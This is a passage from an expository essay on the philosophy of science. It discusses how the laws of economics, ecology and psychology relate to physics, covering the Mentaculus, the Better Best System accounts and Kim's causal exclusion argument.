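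Each sector corresponds to a narrow band of speeds. When the bands are narrow enough, a smooth density hardly changes between a red band and the black band next to it, so each colour gets about half the probability of the pair. If the density has a single peak, whose height is h per turn, then

|Pr(red) − 1/2| ≤ h/(2n).

As n grows, the chance of red approaches 1/2 for any smooth spread of speeds. A person's hand and an electric motor can therefore both realise "spinning the wheel" and give red equally often, even if they have nothing else in common. Butterfield describes the general principle that when macrostates divide the space of microstates intricately enough, many different distributions over the microstates give each macrostate about the same probability.

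For any given spread of speeds, enough sectors will bring the chance of red close to 1/2. But a sufficiently precise machine can make any given wheel stop on red almost every time. The explanation therefore assumes that actual spreads of speed are wider than a single band, which is an assumption about initial conditions.

Averaging over many parts has a similar effect. If 10,000 shoppers each independently have a 50% chance of buying something, the share who buy will typically be within about half a percentage point of 50%, whatever each shopper's reasons. Woodward says that brains must benefit from something like this, because individual neurons behave randomly and sometimes die while a person's behaviour stays much the same.

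However, averaging depends on independence. If all 10,000 shoppers copy the first one, the share is either 0% or 100%, and adding more shoppers does not help. Averaging therefore works well for gases, games of chance and large populations whose members act more or less separately. It is much less reliable for financial markets, where people watch one another and may all sell at once.

### Universality

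The philosopher Robert Batterman has asked how systems that differ at a small scale can show the same pattern at a larger one, a question very close to Papineau's. As Woodward presents it, Batterman's answer comes from physics, where this shared behaviour is called universality and is sometimes precise enough to measure.

The best-known example involves fluids and magnets. Below its critical temperature, a fluid can exist as a liquid and a vapour with different densities. As the temperature T rises towards the critical temperature T_c, the difference between the densities shrinks to zero. A magnet similarly loses its magnetisation at a critical temperature of its own. Close to that point, both quantities are proportional to

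(T_c − T)^β,

where β is about 0.33 for ordinary fluids and for magnets whose atoms can point in only two opposite directions. Getting eight times closer to the critical temperature roughly halves the density difference in the fluid and the magnetisation in the magnet, even though the forces between their parts are quite different.

The explanation relies on a separation of scales. Far from the critical point, what one molecule does affects only its near neighbours. Near the critical point, fluctuations extend much further than the spacing between molecules, and these large fluctuations determine β. Physicists study them with the renormalisation group. They replace each block of neighbouring atoms with one summary value, rescale the result so that it resembles the original system, and repeat.

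At each step, some features of the forces become less important. If a feature shrinks by half whenever the width of a block doubles, it is about a million times smaller after 20 doublings. Two materials with very different forces can therefore end up with the same large-scale description. That description depends mainly on the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the system, for example whether its atoms can point in two directions or many.

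This answers Papineau better than a list of materials that happen to agree, because it identifies the differences that have no effect and explains why they have none. It also shows which properties will differ. Critical temperature, for example, depends on the molecules, and is about 374 °C for water and about 31 °C for carbon dioxide.

Separation of scales also helps explain why different realisers behave alike away from critical points. Liquids made of different molecules obey flow equations of the same form, as long as the flow varies over distances much greater than the molecules' size. According to Woodward, the molecular details enter these equations mainly through a few numbers, such as viscosity. Meteorologists and oceanographers can rely on this because winds and currents are much larger than molecules.

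Woodward thinks that Fodor treated the success of higher-level laws as if it had to seem miraculous from the standpoint of physics, and calls the resulting position dualism in all but name. Fodor accepted that every event is physical, so the label is unfair to that part of his view. But the physical examples support Woodward's main point that a law can apply to very different materials and still have a physical explanation, and that finding the explanation gives us more reason to trust the law.

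### Where no explanation is available

These explanations are incomplete, especially in economics. Gresham's law is one of the easier cases to explain. People respond to the value they expect money to keep, whatever it is made of, and learning explains why people with different brains respond in similar ways. Many generalisations about whole economies are harder to explain. There are too few economies, and conditions change too quickly, for selection to have removed all the unsuitable arrangements. Households and firms influence one another, so averaging may fail. A single central bank or government can also change the course of an economy, so economies lack the wide gap in scale that separates a molecule from an ocean current.

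The Phillips curve shows the risk of relying on a past pattern alone. In 1958 A. W. Phillips found that for almost a century wages in Britain had risen faster when unemployment was low. Many economists came to treat the pattern as a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment, but in the 1970s several countries had high levels of both. Economists could later explain the failure by pointing to expectations and the price of oil, but the record alone had given them little reason to expect the pattern to survive changes in either.

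Psychology has similar gaps. If pain had evolved in Kim's Martians, selection would give us some reason to expect them to avoid damage, but not to become anxious as humans do. The law linking pain to anxiety might still hold for them, but we couldn't be very confident of that without observing them, unless we knew that they shared our mechanism or that selection had favoured that effect.

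## Where the laws of the special sciences come from

Selection and averaging can explain why very different realisers behave alike, but only given suitable initial conditions, which the laws of motion do not guarantee. Loewer gives the example of an ice cube in an isolated pail of warm water. Under the same laws, the ice melts within the hour from some of the microstates that fit this description, while from others it grows as the water gets warmer, or the whole pail disperses into a cloud.

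The same is true of rabbits. By Malthus's law, 100 rabbits whose numbers grow at a rate of 0.1 per year become about 165 in five years. But some microstates that contain 100 healthy rabbits lead to five years without a single birth, without violating any physical law. Whether Malthus's law holds therefore depends partly on the laws of motion and partly on which microstate the world started in. Callender and Cohen find this puzzling. A generalisation is projectible if its past instances support predictions about new ones. The initial microstate is a single fact and so isn't projectible, and they ask how a generalisation that rests partly on it can be. This is called the conspiracy problem because it seems as if the particles in rabbits and coins must have coordinated their starting positions to make ecologists and economists right.

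### Laws in addition to physics

Fodor thought that the laws of the special sciences exist in their own right. Loewer reports a story that Fodor liked to tell, in which God hands the angels a list of psychological laws and orders them to make the laws hold. When the angels ask which physics He would prefer, God replies that He does not care, as long as the fundamental laws and the initial conditions implement the laws on the list. The psychological laws in this story are metaphysically autonomous, because they do not owe their status as laws to anything physical.

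Loewer argues against it using the case described earlier of two worlds, W₁ and W₂, that match in every physical fact and law. Gresham's law is a basic law in W₁ but not in W₂. Since economic facts supervene on physical facts, bad money drives out good equally often in both worlds. The regularity also holds in the same range of physically possible circumstances, because the physical laws are the same.

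Fodor would say that the worlds still differ in their counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different, such as "If the German government had not issued so much paper money in the 1920s, people would not have hoarded gold". On David Lewis's account, a counterfactual is true if its second part holds in the possible worlds most like ours among those where its first part holds. For counterfactuals in purely physical terms, this likeness depends only on physical facts and laws, so they have the same truth values in W₁ and W₂.

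To extend the result to economics, write F > G for "if F were true, G would be true", and let P₁, P₂ and so on be all the physical realisers of F. The physical laws then guarantee that F is true exactly when one of the realisers is present. Loewer relies on the principle that statements equivalent in this way are interchangeable in counterfactuals:

F > G if and only if (P₁ or P₂ or …) > G.

The same goes for G and its realisers. Every economic counterfactual therefore has the same truth value as some physical one, and all physical counterfactuals have the same truth values in W₁ and W₂. The argument covers only suppositions that physical laws allow. If physics had been Newtonian instead of quantum mechanical, perhaps Gresham's law would still have held in W₁ but not in W₂. Loewer accepts this difference but considers it very slight, since nobody can change the laws of physics to find out.

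Fodor could reject the principle and insist that F > G is true only if a law links F and G as such. But a finance minister in W₂ would then be wrong to think that a flood of paper money would drive out gold, even though it would do so in every relevant physical possibility. Economists in W₂ would also have the same evidence and make the same successful predictions as their counterparts in W₁, so the extra law seems to make no difference. This does not prove that there are no such laws, but they cannot solve the conspiracy problem, because if the particles in W₂ conform to Gresham's law without an extra law, then the extra law in W₁ is not what makes the particles there conform.

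Cartwright avoids the argument by giving up supervenience. On her view, things have capacities, such as an aspirin's capacity to relieve headaches, and no level of description fixes what happens at all the others, so she doesn't need to explain how the levels fit together. Callender and Cohen reject her view because they think the evidence that small things make up large ones is as good as any in science.

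### Arbuthnot's run of boys

The best reason for wanting more than the laws of motion is Kitcher's argument about Arbuthnot's London birth records, which show more boys than girls in each of 82 years. Kitcher thinks that physics would leave this pattern looking like a coincidence, and that biology supplies the missing explanation.

Loewer replies that an additional biological law of motion would not help. If the run already follows from the physical laws and the initial state, a further law adds nothing. If it does not follow, either the new law conflicts with physics or physics was never complete. But he also thinks Kitcher is partly right, because the fundamental laws of motion can be complete in their own domain and still leave out something that an explanation needs.

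Whether a run of 82 years with more boys born than girls is a coincidence depends on the probabilities, and deterministic laws of motion do not supply any. If every year were equally likely to produce more boys or more girls, the run would have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²⁵. If instead 10,000 babies are born each year and each independently has a 51.6% chance of being a boy, the probability is about 94%.

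Loewer makes a related point about a demon that knows the laws, the exact state of the world, and which microstates realise which economic facts. If Gresham's law had no exceptions, the demon could check every microstate in which bad money enters circulation and find that each one leads to hoarding. It could therefore see how the German case generalises to other countries, which some philosophers deny. Since the law does have exceptions, the demon would find that only some of these microstates lead to hoarding, and it would need a measure to say how much the exceptions matter.

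### Probabilities from the early universe

The philosopher of physics David Albert and Loewer take the measure from statistical mechanics. In the nineteenth century Ludwig Boltzmann identified the entropy of a macrostate M with the size of its region of phase space:

S(M) = k log μ(X_M),

where k is the constant in the ideal gas law and μ is the standard measure. When 10 grams of ice melt in a large pail of water at 20 °C, the entropy rises by about 0.83 joules per kelvin. The region therefore becomes larger by a factor of about e to the power of 6 × 10²². Boltzmann treated sizes as probabilities. If all the microstates compatible with a half-melted ice cube are equally likely, in the sense that probability is proportional to volume, it is overwhelmingly likely that the ice will go on melting.

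The same reasoning gives absurd results about the past. The fundamental laws work equally well in both directions of time (with minor exceptions), so the calculation also implies that the ice cube was almost certainly smaller an hour ago and formed spontaneously from warm water. Applied to the whole world, it implies that the London birth records probably formed by chance out of disorder, without any clerk having written them. It would also undermine physicists' experimental records, and with them the evidence for the laws of motion.

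Albert and Loewer therefore apply the measure to the beginning of the universe instead of the present. Their theory has three parts:

1. The fundamental laws of motion.
2. The Past Hypothesis, which says that the universe began in a particular macrostate of very low entropy, M(0).
3. The Statistical Postulate, which assigns a uniform probability distribution to the microstates in M(0).

They call this theory the Mentaculus, after the "probability map of the universe" that a character works on in the Coen brothers' film *A Serious Man*.

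Let X₀ be the region of phase space for M(0), and let A and B be any two regions. The probability that the world is in B at time u, given that it is in A at time t, is

Pr(B at u | A at t) = μ{x in X₀ : φₜ(x) in A and φᵤ(x) in B} / μ{x in X₀ : φₜ(x) in A}.

The formula gives the share, by volume, of the initial microstates leading to A at time t that also lead to B at time u. If A is the region where bad money has just entered circulation at a fixed exchange rate and B is the region where people hoard gold, this share is the physical probability that Gresham's law holds in that situation. Most initial microstates never lead to an economy, but this does not affect the result, because the formula counts only those that lead to A. A and B do not need short physical descriptions, as long as their volumes are well defined. For terms such as "money" that depend on the past, A can be a set of histories,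 since each initial microstate fixes a whole history.

The twelve-state cycle shows how information about a system's starting point can correct a false conclusion about its more recent past. Suppose we know only that the system is low now, and treat the states 0 to 5 as equally likely. One step ago it was in state 11, 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the probability that it was high is 1/6. Now suppose we also know that it started in 0, 1 or 2 four steps ago. It must then be in 4, 5 or 6, and since it is low, it must be in 4 or 5. One step ago it was therefore in 3 or 4, so it was certainly low.

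The Past Hypothesis also gives the special sciences a direction in time that the laws of motion lack. Melting, hoarding and reproduction typically happen in one order, and Gresham's law has no reverse counterpart. According to Loewer, the Past Hypothesis explains why we can have records of the past but not of the future. A photograph of the end of a race shows who won only if the film was blank beforehand. Every record requires an earlier "ready" state, and the earliest such state is the universe's low-entropy beginning.

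Tim Maudlin has objected that many other probability distributions over M(0) would give the same results as the uniform one. Loewer accepts that this may be true, and prefers the uniform distribution because it is the simplest. It can count in the theory's favour that its results don't depend on the exact distribution, just as a roulette wheel is better for giving red half the time for almost any smooth spread of speeds. If the laws of motion are random, as in some versions of quantum mechanics, they supply the probabilities and the Statistical Postulate becomes unnecessary, but the Past Hypothesis is still needed.

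Loewer presents the extension from melting ice to Gresham's law as a conjecture. A would have to include the existence of people, money, courts and governments, along with whatever else "other things being equal" covers, and the probability of hoarding should then be high. Nobody has done this calculation or could do it. Albert argues, just as ambitiously, that the theory assigns a high probability to the spatula in an unfamiliar apartment being in the kitchen, because people made the spatula and decided where to keep it.

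### Whether the probabilities agree

Callender and Cohen accept this explanation of thermodynamics, at least for the sake of argument, but see no evidence that it extends to ecology, where probabilities are defined on a different state space. A history that is ordinary on one space can be extraordinary on another, as in the coin-flip example. Albert and Loewer need the generalisations that succeed in the special sciences to match closely those that the physical measure makes probable. Callender and Cohen think such a match would be astonishing.

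The difference between the spaces is not a problem by itself, because the physical measure also gives probabilities to ecological states. Each microstate has one ecological description, so the probability of an ecological state E is the share of initial microstates that lead to E. This probability either agrees with the ecologist's figure or does not, even if no one can calculate which.

Loewer's side can also cite the success of the generalisations in G. If a die shows a three in about one throw out of six over many throws, we conclude that the probability of a three is about 1/6, because continued luck is not a good explanation. Callender and Cohen answer that people are very good at finding patterns, and that some of these patterns may fit the data by luck. Their point holds for past success. If someone tests a thousand patterns, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of fitting the data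 by luck, the probability that at least one fits is about 63%. But a lucky pattern is no more likely than before to fit the next set of data, and ecologists have kept using Malthus's law successfully with new populations.

A special initial condition could produce a lasting regularity that is improbable under the measure. The low-entropy beginning of the universe is an example, since M(0) takes up a tiny fraction of the phase space. Albert and Loewer dealt with it by making the Past Hypothesis a law. If ecologists found a lasting regularity that was improbable even given M(0), physicists could likewise add another condition. They could then keep the theory, but its three parts would no longer be enough to account for all the sciences.

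Callender and Cohen also worry about generalisations that are in T but not in G, because Albert and Loewer seem to count them as laws even if no scientist wanted them. For example, whenever someone pays with a coin in a market hall, the two halves of the hall contain the same number of air molecules to within one per cent. The measure makes this extremely probable, but it is not a law of economics. The philosopher Arianne Shahvisi replies that nobody has claimed that high probability is enough to make a generalisation a law, since Albert and Loewer also require simplicity and strength. This answers the objection, but it means the measure alone does not determine which generalisations belong to economics.

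Shahvisi thinks the other mismatch, in which the measure makes successful generalisations improbable, does not occur. She argues that Callender and Cohen treat the generalisations as thousands of separate coincidences, when many of them depend on one another. For instance, the behaviour of calcium ions explains how nerves activate muscles, which in turn explains how animals move. If the measure makes the behaviour of the ions probable, the generalisations about muscles and movement need not be further coincidences.

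Her main example is Kleiber's law, which relates an animal's metabolic rate B to its mass M:

B = B₀M^(3/4),

where B₀ is a constant. A cat with a hundred times the mass of a mouse uses energy only about 32 times as fast. Small animals have more surface for their mass, so they lose heat faster and have to produce more of it per gram. If surface area were all that mattered, the exponent would be 2/3 and the cat's rate would be about 22 times the mouse's. Shahvisi follows biologists who trace the difference to the branching network of blood vessels, which natural selection has made efficient at supplying cells. The whole process requires food, which stores energy from sunlight, and the Sun can shine as it does only because the universe began so far from equilibrium.

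This account makes it less mysterious that the particles in a mouse follow Kleiber's law. It shows that the law depends on the Past Hypothesis. It does not show that the law is probable given the Past Hypothesis and the Statistical Postulate, as Albert and Loewer claim. Shahvisi accepts that she has not done the calculation and regards her account as a more practical reason to believe their claim. Biologists still disagree about the law's exponent and how to explain it. Her argument is strongest where the links between levels are well understood, as with calcium ions and muscles, and weakest for economics, where they are not.

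### Which assumptions count as laws

Albert and Loewer count the Past Hypothesis as a law, even though it describes one macrostate at one time. They rely on David Lewis's best system account, in which laws are summaries of what happens. Truths about the world can be organised into axioms and their consequences in many ways. Adding axioms usually makes a system stronger, meaning more informative about the world, but also less simple. The best system has the best balance of simplicity and strength, and its axioms and theorems are the laws. Adding the Past Hypothesis and the Statistical Postulate makes a system only slightly less simple, and all of thermodynamics then follows from it.

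In *Is the Mentaculus the Best System of Our World?*, Hemmo and Shenker quote a story that Albert uses to explain the idea. In the story, you have an audience with God, who begins to recite every fact about the world. You are short of time, so you ask for something briefer that will help you get by in it. The laws are the best answer to this request.

Frisch (2010), in *From Arbuthnot to Boltzmann*, finds a tension between this practical view of laws and the claim that physics is fundamental. If a system's strength depends partly on its usefulness to people, then the best system should also include the laws of the special sciences. The person in Albert's story could do much more with Gresham's law than with a probability distribution over the microstates of the early universe. Albert and Loewer could reply that their system already implies Gresham's law, so adding it as an axiom would make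 the system longer without adding information. But nobody can derive Gresham's law from the Mentaculus, so people cannot use that information unless the law is stated separately. Albert and Loewer therefore have to choose between a standard of strength that ignores human limits and one that admits special-science laws as separate axioms.

Hemmo and Shenker think the system already has more laws than it needs. Their alternative, Flat Physicalism, assumes only the laws of motion and what people can now observe of the world. They hold that the two further laws are unnecessary because one can infer the early macrostate from these assumptions, if the Past Hypothesis is true, and because the probabilities describe how often things happen in the actual history of the world. They also object that if physicists chose the measure because it makes the observed facts likely, the measure cannot explain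 those facts.

The puzzle about the past makes it hard to do without the Past Hypothesis. If we combine the present macrostate with the laws of motion and a uniform measure, we reach the absurd conclusion that our records formed by chance. Hemmo and Shenker reject that measure, and they allow induction as well as deduction. They also accept that some of what we seem to observe may be false. But inferring a low-entropy past from old records by induction requires some principle that the laws of motion do not supply. Whether we call that principle a law or a rule of inference matters less than one might think from the dispute about the length of the system.

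Their more serious objection is that a probability chosen only to fit the facts does not explain them. For example, a 51.6% chance of a boy does not explain the birth records if we chose that figure only because it fits the records. Albert and Loewer can answer that one simple distribution fits a vast range of facts besides those that led physicists to adopt it. This is a good answer for heat, gases and melting ice, where physicists have tested the predictions, but Albert and Loewer cannot yet give it for rabbits and money.

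Hemmo and Shenker also argue that a physicalist cannot accept real multiple realisation. If cases of flu had no physical feature in common, not even an effect on an epidemiologist's brain, only something non-physical could make them all flu. Albert has doubts about multiple realisation too. He points out that some physical systems, such as epidemiologists, can distinguish fairly reliably between a world with a flu epidemic and one without, so there must be a mechanical way of sorting the microstates. But the probability formula requires only a region of phase space with a definite volume, so it works the same way whether or not the microstates in that region share a physical feature.

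### A best system for each science

In their Better Best System account, Callender and Cohen keep the idea that laws are good summaries but give up the idea of a single best one. A science begins with a set of kinds K, such as rabbits and foxes, or prices and wages. A true generalisation is a law relative to K if it belongs to every system that, when stated in terms of K, best balances simplicity and strength. Malthus's law can therefore be a law of ecology without following from anything in physics.

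K matters because simplicity depends on vocabulary. In an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, a thing is "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain date, or blue and not observed before then. In a language with "grue" as a basic word and no word for "green", it takes a complicated sentence to say that all emeralds are green. Lewis saw a more extreme problem. For any system S, we can invent a predicate F that is true of all and only the things in worlds where S holds. "Everything is F" is then as simple as a law can be, and it implies everything that S does.

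Lewis avoided this by requiring laws to use "perfectly natural" properties, such as mass and charge. Callender and Cohen object that we could never discover which properties these are, because two worlds could match in everything anyone could observe or calculate and still differ in which properties are perfectly natural. On their own view, the only thing wrong with F is that no scientists are interested in it. Loewer has since proposed another solution, the Package Deal Approach, which Hemmo and Shenker discuss. On this approach, physicists choose the fundamental properties and the laws together, and the best package has to account for large-scale facts in terms of small-scale ones. This keeps physics central, whereas Callender and Cohen let the scientists in each field choose for themselves.

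They do not try to explain the apparent conspiracy away. They argue first that an event is objectively surprising only if a law makes it improbable. If the best system for physics contains no probability distribution over initial conditions, an initial state that led to rabbits is no more improbable than the speed of light. They also argue that even if physics does contain such a distribution, the problem is symmetrical. Physicists may wonder why particles behave as Malthus's law says, but ecologists can equally wonder why rabbits fall down instead of up, which the best system in ecological terms does not explain. They conclude that if every science has a conspiracy problem, none does.

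The symmetry is incomplete. A physicist can explain to an ecologist why rabbits fall, but on the Better Best System account, ecologists may have a law for why rabbits multiply without anyone being able to explain why the particles conform to it. Shahvisi objects that Callender and Cohen show that the problem is shared without solving it. They could fairly reply that every explanation ends somewhere. But cases such as Kleiber's law suggest that scientists can often continue the explanation below the level of the special science, so it would be a mistake to stop looking for one.

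Callender and Cohen also expect that different sciences will often give different chances for the same event. The best system for physics has to cover galaxies as well as rabbits, and it may sacrifice some accuracy about rabbits for simplicity. Suppose the ecological chance that a rabbit population will grow is 90% and the physical chance is 1%. Someone who treated both as guides to fair betting would pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the population grows, and would sell the same ticket for 1 cent. They would lose 89 cents whether or not the population grew. Callender and Cohen say that the two chances do not contradict each other because each is relative to its own system. List and Pivato say something similar about chances at different levels. Both views face the same difficulty, which is that a person deciding how much to bet still needs a single number.

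### Laws with exceptions and ideal conditions

In *Better Best Systems*, Backmann and Reutlinger argue that the account does not fit the laws it is meant for. Their example is the law of demand, according to which, under perfect competition, the price of a product rises if demand for it rises and supply stays the same. Callender and Cohen count only true generalisations as laws, but this one is false without a qualification, because governments and natural disasters sometimes interfere with prices. If we add "unless something interferes" and count anything that prevents the price rise as interference, the law is trivially true. This is called Lange's dilemma, after the philosopher Marc Lange.

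Callender and Cohen say that several solutions are available but do not choose one. Markus Schrenk, who developed a similar account of laws, proposes listing the exceptions, as in "All tigers are striped, except Bino the albino tiger". Backmann and Reutlinger object that the list does not explain why Bino is an exception. Fodor proposed adding a condition C that, with the original condition, is enough to bring about the effect. But C often belongs to another science. For example, an earthquake can disrupt a market, but "earthquake" is not a term of economics. If we add geological and physical terms to K, economics no longer has its own best system. Callender and Cohen argued against Lewis that higher-level laws are redundant or too complicated in a system that also contains the lower-level ones, and this objection would then apply to their own account.

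The best reply is probably to make the laws statistical. "When demand rises and supply does not, the price usually rises" can be true despite earthquakes, has definite content, and uses only economic terms. It is weaker than the original and does not identify the exceptions, but economists often cannot identify them in advance either. The Mentaculus has the same advantage, since a law with exceptions becomes a conditional probability somewhat below 1. Loewer still has to specify which conditions to include in A, which he leaves as open as Callender and Cohen do.

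Statistical laws do not help with the other objection, about idealisation. Perfect competition requires, among other things, that every buyer and seller have complete information, and real markets almost never meet this condition. The law of demand is then either false of real markets or true only because it applies to hardly any. A false law cannot be in a best system of truths, and a law that applies to almost nothing makes the system longer without making it stronger. David Braddon-Mitchell's version of the best system account, which Backmann and Reutlinger mention, allows false laws if they improve the balance enough. Callender and Cohen could adopt it, but they would have to stop requiring laws to be true. They could also say that real markets approximately obey the law, but Backmann and Reutlinger doubt that this covers every idealisation and point out that "approximately" needs explaining.

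### How much independence each account allows

The three accounts give the special sciences different kinds of autonomy:

| | Extra laws (Fodor) | The Mentaculus | Better Best System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why Gresham's law is a law | It is basic | Physics makes hoarding probable when bad money circulates | It belongs to the best system in economic terms |
| Must the physical probabilities favour it? | No | Yes | No |
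| Could worlds with the same physical facts and laws differ over it? | Yes | No | No |

All three are compatible with methodological autonomy, since even on Albert and Loewer's view an ecologist can discover Malthus's law without knowing any physics. They are also compatible with explanatory autonomy. Shahvisi, who defends the Mentaculus, gives the example of Zimbabwe in 2009, where Gresham's law reversed. Hyperinflation had destroyed the value of the Zimbabwe dollar, and once it became legal to trade in other currencies, people refused the local one, so the good money drove out the bad. A complete history of the particles involved would include these events but would not show that the change in the rules mattered.

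Callender and Cohen say that their Better Best System account gives the special sciences a kind of metaphysical autonomy, in that a law of ecology does not have to follow from the laws and probabilities of physics. On their account, two worlds that match in all their physical facts and laws still have the same ecological laws. Both worlds contain the same rabbits, so the same ecological generalisations are true in both, and the same ones best summarise the facts about rabbits. Loewer's argument against Fodor therefore does not count against their account.

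Callender and Cohen disagree with Albert and Loewer about what to say if physics gives a low probability to a generalisation that works well in ecology. Callender and Cohen would still call it a law. They object that on Albert and Loewer's view physics could disqualify a generalisation that meets every standard ecologists have. But in a passage that Hemmo and Shenker quote, Albert says that such a conflict would show that the physical theory, the special-science explanation or both are wrong. A long record of success in ecology could therefore count against the physical probabilities. Nobody knows of such a conflict yet, because nobody can calculate what probability physics gives to Malthus's law.

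## Whether physical causes exclude higher-level causes

Even if physics makes hoarding probable whenever bad money circulates, the bad money may not cause the hoarding. Kim argued that it cannot, unless economic properties reduce to physical ones. He developed this exclusion argument for the mind, asking how a decision could cause an arm to rise when a brain state was already enough to raise it. The premises apply equally to other special sciences. Let M be a higher-level property, such as bad money being in circulation, and B a later physical effect, such as gold coins moving into strongboxes.

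1. M supervenes on the physical facts, so whenever M is present, some physical property P is present that guarantees M.
2. M is not identical with P, because other physical properties could realise it.
3. Every physical effect that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. For B, this is presumably P.
4. Effects do not regularly have two sufficient causes at once.

Kim concluded that P alone causes the effect. Saying that M causes only other higher-level properties, such as a shortage of gold money, doesn't avoid this conclusion, because M could cause the shortage only by causing a physical state that realises it. According to *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023), Kim still accepted that there are mental causes, and so rejected the view that they are irreducible. He therefore gave up premise 2 on the list. His jade dilemma also attacked irreducibility, but with an argument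 about evidence and laws.

### Examining the premises

A firing squad illustrates what premise 4 is meant to rule out. Two bullets may each be enough to kill the prisoner, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if every human action had two independent causes. However, M and P are not independent. List and Menzies point out in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* that we can ask what would have happened if only one soldier had fired, but not what would have happened if P had been present without M. Some of Kim's critics therefore accept that B has two sufficient causes and deny that this is a coincidence.

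To exclude M as a cause, Kim needs a stronger principle than one that only rules out coincidences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives the principle as an exceptionless rule that no event has more than one sufficient cause. List and Menzies use a narrower version: if a property F is causally sufficient for G, then no distinct property that supervenes on F causes G.

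Premise 3 also goes beyond the completeness of physics, which concerns what the physical state fixes, not what it causes. In classical mechanics, the state of the world at noon fixes its state at both 11 a.m. and 1 p.m., but nobody thinks the noon state causes the earlier one. Weslake, in his chapter of Robertson and Wilson's edited collection, grants the premise but notes that it is an open question whether fundamental physical theories describe causes at all.

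Yates (2024), in *From Multilevel Explanation to Downward Causation*, finds a further gap in Kim's argument. A physical event could be sufficient for an effect only because it instantly produces a non-physical event that helps bring the effect about. To rule this out, Kim has to say that the physical properties of the cause supply all the causal powers the effect needs. Yates accepts this, but denies that properties can contribute to an effect only by supplying powers. For example, when forces of 3 and 4 newtons act on a particle at right angles to each other, the total force is 5 newtons. The particles' basic properties generate the two forces, and Yates argues that higher-level properties partly determine how the forces combine. If he is right, higher-level causes are possible in principle, but someone would still have to show that being money contributes to effects in this way.

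### If there were no lowest level

The exclusion principle isn't specific to physics, so it applies between any two levels. If a molecular state excludes the economic property it realises, then an atomic state should exclude the molecular one, and so on down. Ned Block objected that if there were no lowest level, every property would have a finer one beneath it that excluded it, so nothing would cause anything.

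Nobody knows whether there is a lowest level, so Kim's principle would leave open whether striking a match ever lights it. We have much better evidence that matches light when struck than that there is a lowest level, which is a reason to doubt the principle whether or not a lowest level exists.

Kim responds by appealing to identity. If the molecular state is the atomic state under another description, there is only one cause, so nothing is excluded. This stops causal powers from draining to lower levels wherever such identities hold. But multiple realisability, the usual reason for denying that money is identical with any of its physical forms, is also common within physics. If Kim can identify the temperature of a gas with a property that all its realisers share, a defender of economics can ask why money can't be treated the same way.

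### Holding the physical base fixed

To find out whether a falling barometer causes storms, we have to hold the air pressure fixed, because a drop in pressure causes both. If we force the needle down while the pressure stays the same, no storm follows. Kim's argument can seem to be the same test applied to M. If we hold P fixed and change M, the effect stays the same, so M appears to cause the effect no more than the needle causes storms.

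Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober reply that there is no such test. P is sufficient for M, so one cannot remove M and leave P in place. In a passage that Butterfield quotes, they describe this as being asked "to ponder the imponderable". The air pressure causes both the storm and the barometer reading, but P is what M consists of on this occasion, not a cause of it.

In phase space, holding P fixed while changing the higher-level property would mean keeping the system at a microstate x while moving it to a cell that does not contain x, which is impossible. In the twelve-state cycle, for example, the state cannot stay at 4 and become odd. To test whether being even now makes the system odd at the next step, one has to change the state itself, for instance from 4 to 7. The next state is then even instead of odd.

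Probabilistic accounts of causation lead to the same conclusion. On the account that Sober discusses, M can be a cause of B only if, in some background conditions X,

Pr(B | M and X) > Pr(B | not-M and X),

and in no background conditions is the inequality reversed. If X includes P, then "not-M and X" has a probability of zero, and the term on the right is undefined.

Hoffmann-Kolss, in the same collection as Weslake, gives an example from outside the philosophy of mind. Suppose researchers want to know whether a plant grows better when a region gets more than 70 millimetres of rain a month in summer. They would not try to hold the rainfall at exactly 65 millimetres while varying whether it exceeds 70.

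To find out whether a higher-level property M passes the test, someone still has to change M and see whether B changes, and often it will not. The reply also doesn't prove that M is a cause. Baltimore (2010), in *Defending the Piggyback Principle against Shapiro and Sober's Empirical Approach*, argues that Kim relies on a different idea, that a supervening property with no causal powers beyond those of its base does not cause the effect unless it is identical with the base. Applying this principle does not require changing M while holding P fixed, so the incoherence of that test does not refute it. But the principle does not explain why a cause must add something to its own realiser, and without an explanation, someone who thinks that causes only have to pass experimental tests has no reason to accept it.

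Kim said that the causation at issue is production, in which a cause generates its effect, and that this is a stronger relation than dependence. List and Menzies object that he never made clear what production is. If it means only that the effect reliably follows, then a man who takes contraceptive pills produces his own failure to become pregnant, even though taking them makes no difference to that result.

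### Red and crimson

The philosopher Stephen Yablo used the example of a pigeon trained to peck at red things to argue that a cause should contain the right amount of detail for its effect, a requirement he called proportionality. Butterfield adapts the example to a bullfight. Suppose a bull charges at anything red, and the matador's cape is crimson. The bull charges because the cape is red. Being crimson is too specific to count as the cause, since the bull would also have charged at a scarlet cape.

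List and Menzies turn this into a definition. The presence of C makes a difference to E if two counterfactuals are true:

1. If C were present, E would be present.
2. If C were absent, E would be absent.

Let C be a region of phase space, and let E be the region of microstates that lead to the effect. C is a difference-making cause if the microstates in C nearest to the actual one all lie in E, and the nearest microstates outside C all lie outside E. "Nearest" means most similar in the respects that matter, which need not correspond to distance in phase space.

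The first condition rules out causes that are too vague, and the second rules out causes that are too specific. List and Menzies illustrate both with a drug that comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 milligrams and cures an illness at 150 or above. A patient takes 150 milligrams and recovers.

| Candidate cause | Do all similar patients with it recover? | Do all similar patients without it stay ill? |
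|---|---|---|
| More than 50 mg | No, 100 mg is too little | Yes |
| Exactly 150 mg | Yes | No, 200 mg also works |
| At least 150 mg | Yes | Yes |

The first candidate would pass under Lewis's own theory of counterfactuals. He held that no other world is as similar to the actual world as it is to itself, so if a patient took more than 50 milligrams and recovered, the first counterfactual is automatically true. List and Menzies therefore allow other possibilities to count as just as near as what actually happened.

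### Exclusion in either direction

Kim's principle fails under this definition. The cape's being crimson is sufficient for the charge, but the cause is its being red, which supervenes on its being crimson. List and Menzies then consider a weaker principle, that a property and its realiser never both make a difference to the same effect. They prove that it holds in some systems and fails in others.

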